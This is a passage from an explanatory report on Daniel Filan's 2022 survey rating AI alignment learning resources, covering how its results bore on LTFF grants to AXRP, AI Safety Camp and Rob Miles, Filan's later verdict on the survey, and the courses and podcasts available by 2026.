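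The influences reported in Coefficient Giving's survey mostly date from 2020 to 2022, so it is the closest match to the period Filan covered. However, Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that try to bring people into the field, and they may have been thinking about programmes it funded because they knew who was asking. Many also worked outside technical alignment. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the resources rated most useful in Filan's survey were the main reasons people entered the field.

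80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is based on answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations. When asked how applicants could improve their skills, they mentioned courses by BlueDot, the organisation behind AI Safety Fundamentals, more often than any other programme. This agrees with the strong recommendations for AGISF in Filan's survey. Several employers said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented applicants enough about AI to be hired, but they excluded technical research roles, the kind of work Filan's newcomers wanted.

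## What did the survey imply, and did it change anything?

Filan hoped people would use the ratings to decide what to read or attend, but he gave little advice himself. Readers who want more have to infer it from his figures, which describe the resources of 2022.

### Where a beginner might have started

A sensible order for a beginner would have been a few of Rob Miles's videos, then AGISF, then specialist material such as AXRP. Both newcomers and professionals recommended AGISF a little more strongly than the videos, but the course took far more time. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, participants in the round that began in February 2023 did eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, at around four hours a week, or about 48 hours in total. Watching a video or two first would have let beginners find out quickly whether the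 subject interested them enough to apply.

Machine learning researchers who dislike speculation are a likely exception. They might have done better to start with technical articles, given how participants in Gates and Burns's study reacted.

Professionals were reluctant to recommend AXRP to beginners, which is a reason to leave it until later, not to skip it. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), had trouble understanding the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who studies alignment through the mathematics of learning, and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. But he had heard that her AXRP interview was a better starting point than earlier material. This is secondhand praise for one episode, but it matches the use Filan had hoped for. Someone who had finished an introductory course could have listened only to the episode on a line of research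 that interested them.

### Choosing an audience

AXRP's ratings suggest that it is hard to serve beginners and researchers with the same show, because stopping to define every term helps beginners but bores experts. Only Miles's videos ranked near the top of all three recommendation lists. Most people who make resources would probably do better to pick one audience and pay attention to that audience's ratings.

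They also have to choose between reaching more people and helping each person more. About 23 of Filan's respondents had used AXRP, and they rated it 2.6 on average. If all of them had rated it 4, the maximum, its total usefulness would have risen from 59 to 92. Thirteen more listeners at the old average would have had the same effect. By this measure, publicity can greatly increase the usefulness of a good resource with a small audience, although people who need persuading to try a podcast may like it less than those who found it themselves.

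Total usefulness counts every user equally, which may not match what a resource's creator wants. Professionals' ratings supplied 22 of AXRP's 59 points (37%), but at most 19 of the 80,000 Hours podcast's 167 (11%). AXRP was therefore at least as useful to the professionals surveyed, despite its lower total. Someone who wanted to help working researchers could reasonably have considered it the more successful podcast.

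### What more money would have bought

AI Safety Camp and conversations with researchers had the highest average ratings. Those ratings are not enough for a funder to conclude that the field needed more of both, because Filan did not ask what each resource cost or whether it could take more people without getting worse.

In a single round, the LTFF granted $5,280 to Filan for his podcast, AXRP, and $85,000 to AI Safety Camp, about 16 times as much, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). Survey respondents rated the camp more useful than AXRP on average, 3.4 to 2.6, but those ratings can't show whether the extra money was well spent.

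Conversations can be expensive too. The LTFF gave Conjecture, an AI safety company, $72,827 to bring together about 40 alignment researchers and other AI researchers for a two-day workshop in Japan, or roughly $1,800 per person. A later grant to AXRP paid for 12 episodes at $1,962 each, so one place at the workshop cost nearly as much as an interview that anyone could listen to. International workshops are an unusually expensive way to get people talking, and two people already at a conference can talk for almost nothing. Filan asked only about conversations at conferences, so his ratings don't show whether a workshop organized for conversation would be as useful.

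Researchers also have limited time. Talking to one beginner for an hour takes that hour away from research, while a recorded talk can reach a thousand people without taking any more of the speaker's time.

Another problem with expansion is that a programme can change from one round to the next, as AI Safety Camp did. An LTFF evaluator recommended against funding a later round, probably the 2023 virtual camp. The evaluator was unexcited by almost all of the proposed research directions and thought the project leaders were markedly weaker than in earlier years. The LTFF could have funded only the promising teams, but there were too few of them.

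Filan's respondents had rated earlier camps, so their enthusiasm does not show that the evaluator was wrong. The respondents and the evaluator may also have been judging different things. A participant who gains practice, confidence and contacts from a project would be right to call the camp useful, even if the project produces so little useful research that a funder who mainly wants good research would be right to turn it down.

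### The LTFF's grant to AXRP

Filan used the survey in one publicly known funding application, giving the LTFF some of the data on how people rated AXRP compared with other alignment resources. Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund, recommended a grant of $23,544 for 12 more episodes, to cover Filan's time, hosting, editing and transcription. Bergal wrote that the survey data had not been examined closely because the case for funding the podcast already seemed fairly strong.

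That case was much the same as the one for an earlier grant that Bergal had recommended. Bergal had listened to or read several episodes and thought that Filan asked good questions and got researchers to discuss interesting parts of their work. Bergal also thought that informal talk could offer things that papers do not. A talk by Jared Kaplan about his paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as they grow, had helped Bergal understand such research better than academic papers did, and at least one AXRP listener seemed to have had a similar experience. Conversations could also reveal why researchers had chosen a project and how confident they were in its conclusions, which published work often leaves unclear.

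Bergal's evidence was thin in that it came mostly from one person's experience, whereas the survey had ratings from about 23 listeners. But a closer look at the survey would probably not have changed the decision. Bergal valued AXRP as a way to understand research, and paid researchers, who were best placed to judge that, were very willing to recommend it to their peers. The low ratings for beginners would have mattered more if Filan had asked for money to make an introduction to the field.

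The way the fund assessed applications also gave it little opportunity to use survey scores. It received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. One fund manager guessed that he and his colleagues made explicit rough cost-benefit calculations for only 5–20% of grants. Most of the time, they relied on judgement and comparisons with similar projects, so they often had no calculation in which to use an average usefulness rating.

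The LTFF later gave Miles $121,575 for a year of videos and other outreach. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explained the decision in *May 2023 to March 2024* without mentioning Filan's survey, in which the videos had done so well. They cited the videos' quality, their typical 100,000 to 200,000 views, and researchers' satisfaction with how Miles presented their ideas. They also noted that he had asked for a stipend of $71,000, well below what he could have earned elsewhere. Their reservations were his low recent output and their belief that his other projects were less valuable than his YouTube channel.

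These reasons included costs and output, which the survey did not cover. The researchers' satisfaction fits the high ratings that professionals gave the videos, but the fund had learned of that satisfaction separately from the survey. The fund had also supported Miles for years and was already happy with his work.

### Filan's verdict on the survey

Filan later reviewed his own post on LessWrong. He wrote the review at least about eight months after the results came out, because he mentioned Bergal's comment, which the LTFF published no earlier than July 2023.

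Filan was glad he had done the survey and shown his work, but he was not sure it had much impact. He did not see people talking about it, and the only page he knew of that linked to the post was the one where Bergal said the data had received little attention.

The post drew some attention at first. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists it with 73 points from readers' votes and 10 comments, while the posts on either side had 39 and 13 points. But even brook, who found the results useful, was already concentrating on AGISF and may not have changed plans as a result.

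Counting links can miss some of the post's influence, because someone who chose a course after reading the post would have had no reason to write about it. CEA could also have used the results privately to decide which materials to promote, though Filan did not say whether it had. Still, he was well placed to hear of any large public effect, and he knew of none.

Filan thought the survey's biggest effect was probably on himself. Working out how to write it helped him settle on the question he now likes to ask people in everyday life, which is whether they have learned something from a resource. He admitted that the post did not convey this well.

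The newer question is easier to answer honestly than "How useful was it?", since a person who says yes can then say what they learned. It also separates learning from enjoyment, which a single usefulness rating can mix together. But it would be a poor way to rank 24 resources, because almost anyone who spends several hours on a book learns something, so most resources would get a yes from nearly everybody. It would also miss much of the benefit of a programme whose participants mainly gained a mentor or a job. It works better in a conversation, where Filan could ask follow-up questions.

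In June 2023, he asked his audience for feedback again, inviting AXRP listeners to take a short survey about where they were in their careers and how the podcast could serve them better (AXRP, 2023). Only three questions were compulsory, all of them multiple choice. The survey could help him adjust the show for existing listeners, but it could not show how AXRP compared with anything else.

Filan also treats donations as evidence, explaining in AXRP's *Supporting the podcast* that they let him and his funders know whether people are getting value from the show. Donating takes more commitment than answering a survey question, but it favours the opinions of people with money to spare, and a student who learned a great deal might give nothing.

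### What a reader can still use

By late 2026, beginners could no longer take AGISF, the survey's top recommendation, in its original form. The team behind it became BlueDot Impact, which now divides the introductory material between two free online courses. Most BlueDot participants start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. They read and write on their own, then discuss the material in groups of about eight with a facilitator. The course is for people considering policy, security and other work as well as technical research.

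BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is closer to what Filan's newcomers wanted. It takes 30 hours and covers methods for aligning AI systems, studying their internal workings, testing them and controlling them. BlueDot strongly recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first, which brings the total to 55 hours, slightly more than AGISF with its project took in early 2023. Applicants need to know the basics of how language models are trained, and BlueDot offers a two-hour course for those who don't.

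The new courses still use small discussion groups, but the 2022 ratings don't apply to them. BlueDot has also grown since then. It now has more than 10,000 former participants and has raised $71 million, so its current students are probably a different mix of people from those who rated AGISF.

Some student groups run programs closer in length to the older course. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week introductory reading group with weekly meetings and no work between them. Its spring 2026 curriculum included how a system's goals can differ from what its designers intended, newer evidence of misalignment, and AI policy.

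Miles was publishing less often by early 2024. Zhang and colleagues reported that he went about a year without releasing a video, then released a very long one that reviewed the year's main events in AI and explained why he had made so few videos.

AXRP still consists of long conversations with researchers, but since the survey Filan and his guests have also discussed topics beyond technical alignment, including AI journalism, legal liability for AI companies and property rights for AI systems. EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that it had replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, so the LTFF can't pay for further episodes. Coefficient Giving and individual patrons now support the show.

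The podcast reached its fiftieth numbered episode in August 2026. In *50*, Filan (2026) talked for more than two and a half hours with Eli Lifland, who in 2022 had tried to explain what everyone in technical alignment was doing and now forecasts AI progress. At the end, Filan asked listeners for feedback through a "super short survey".
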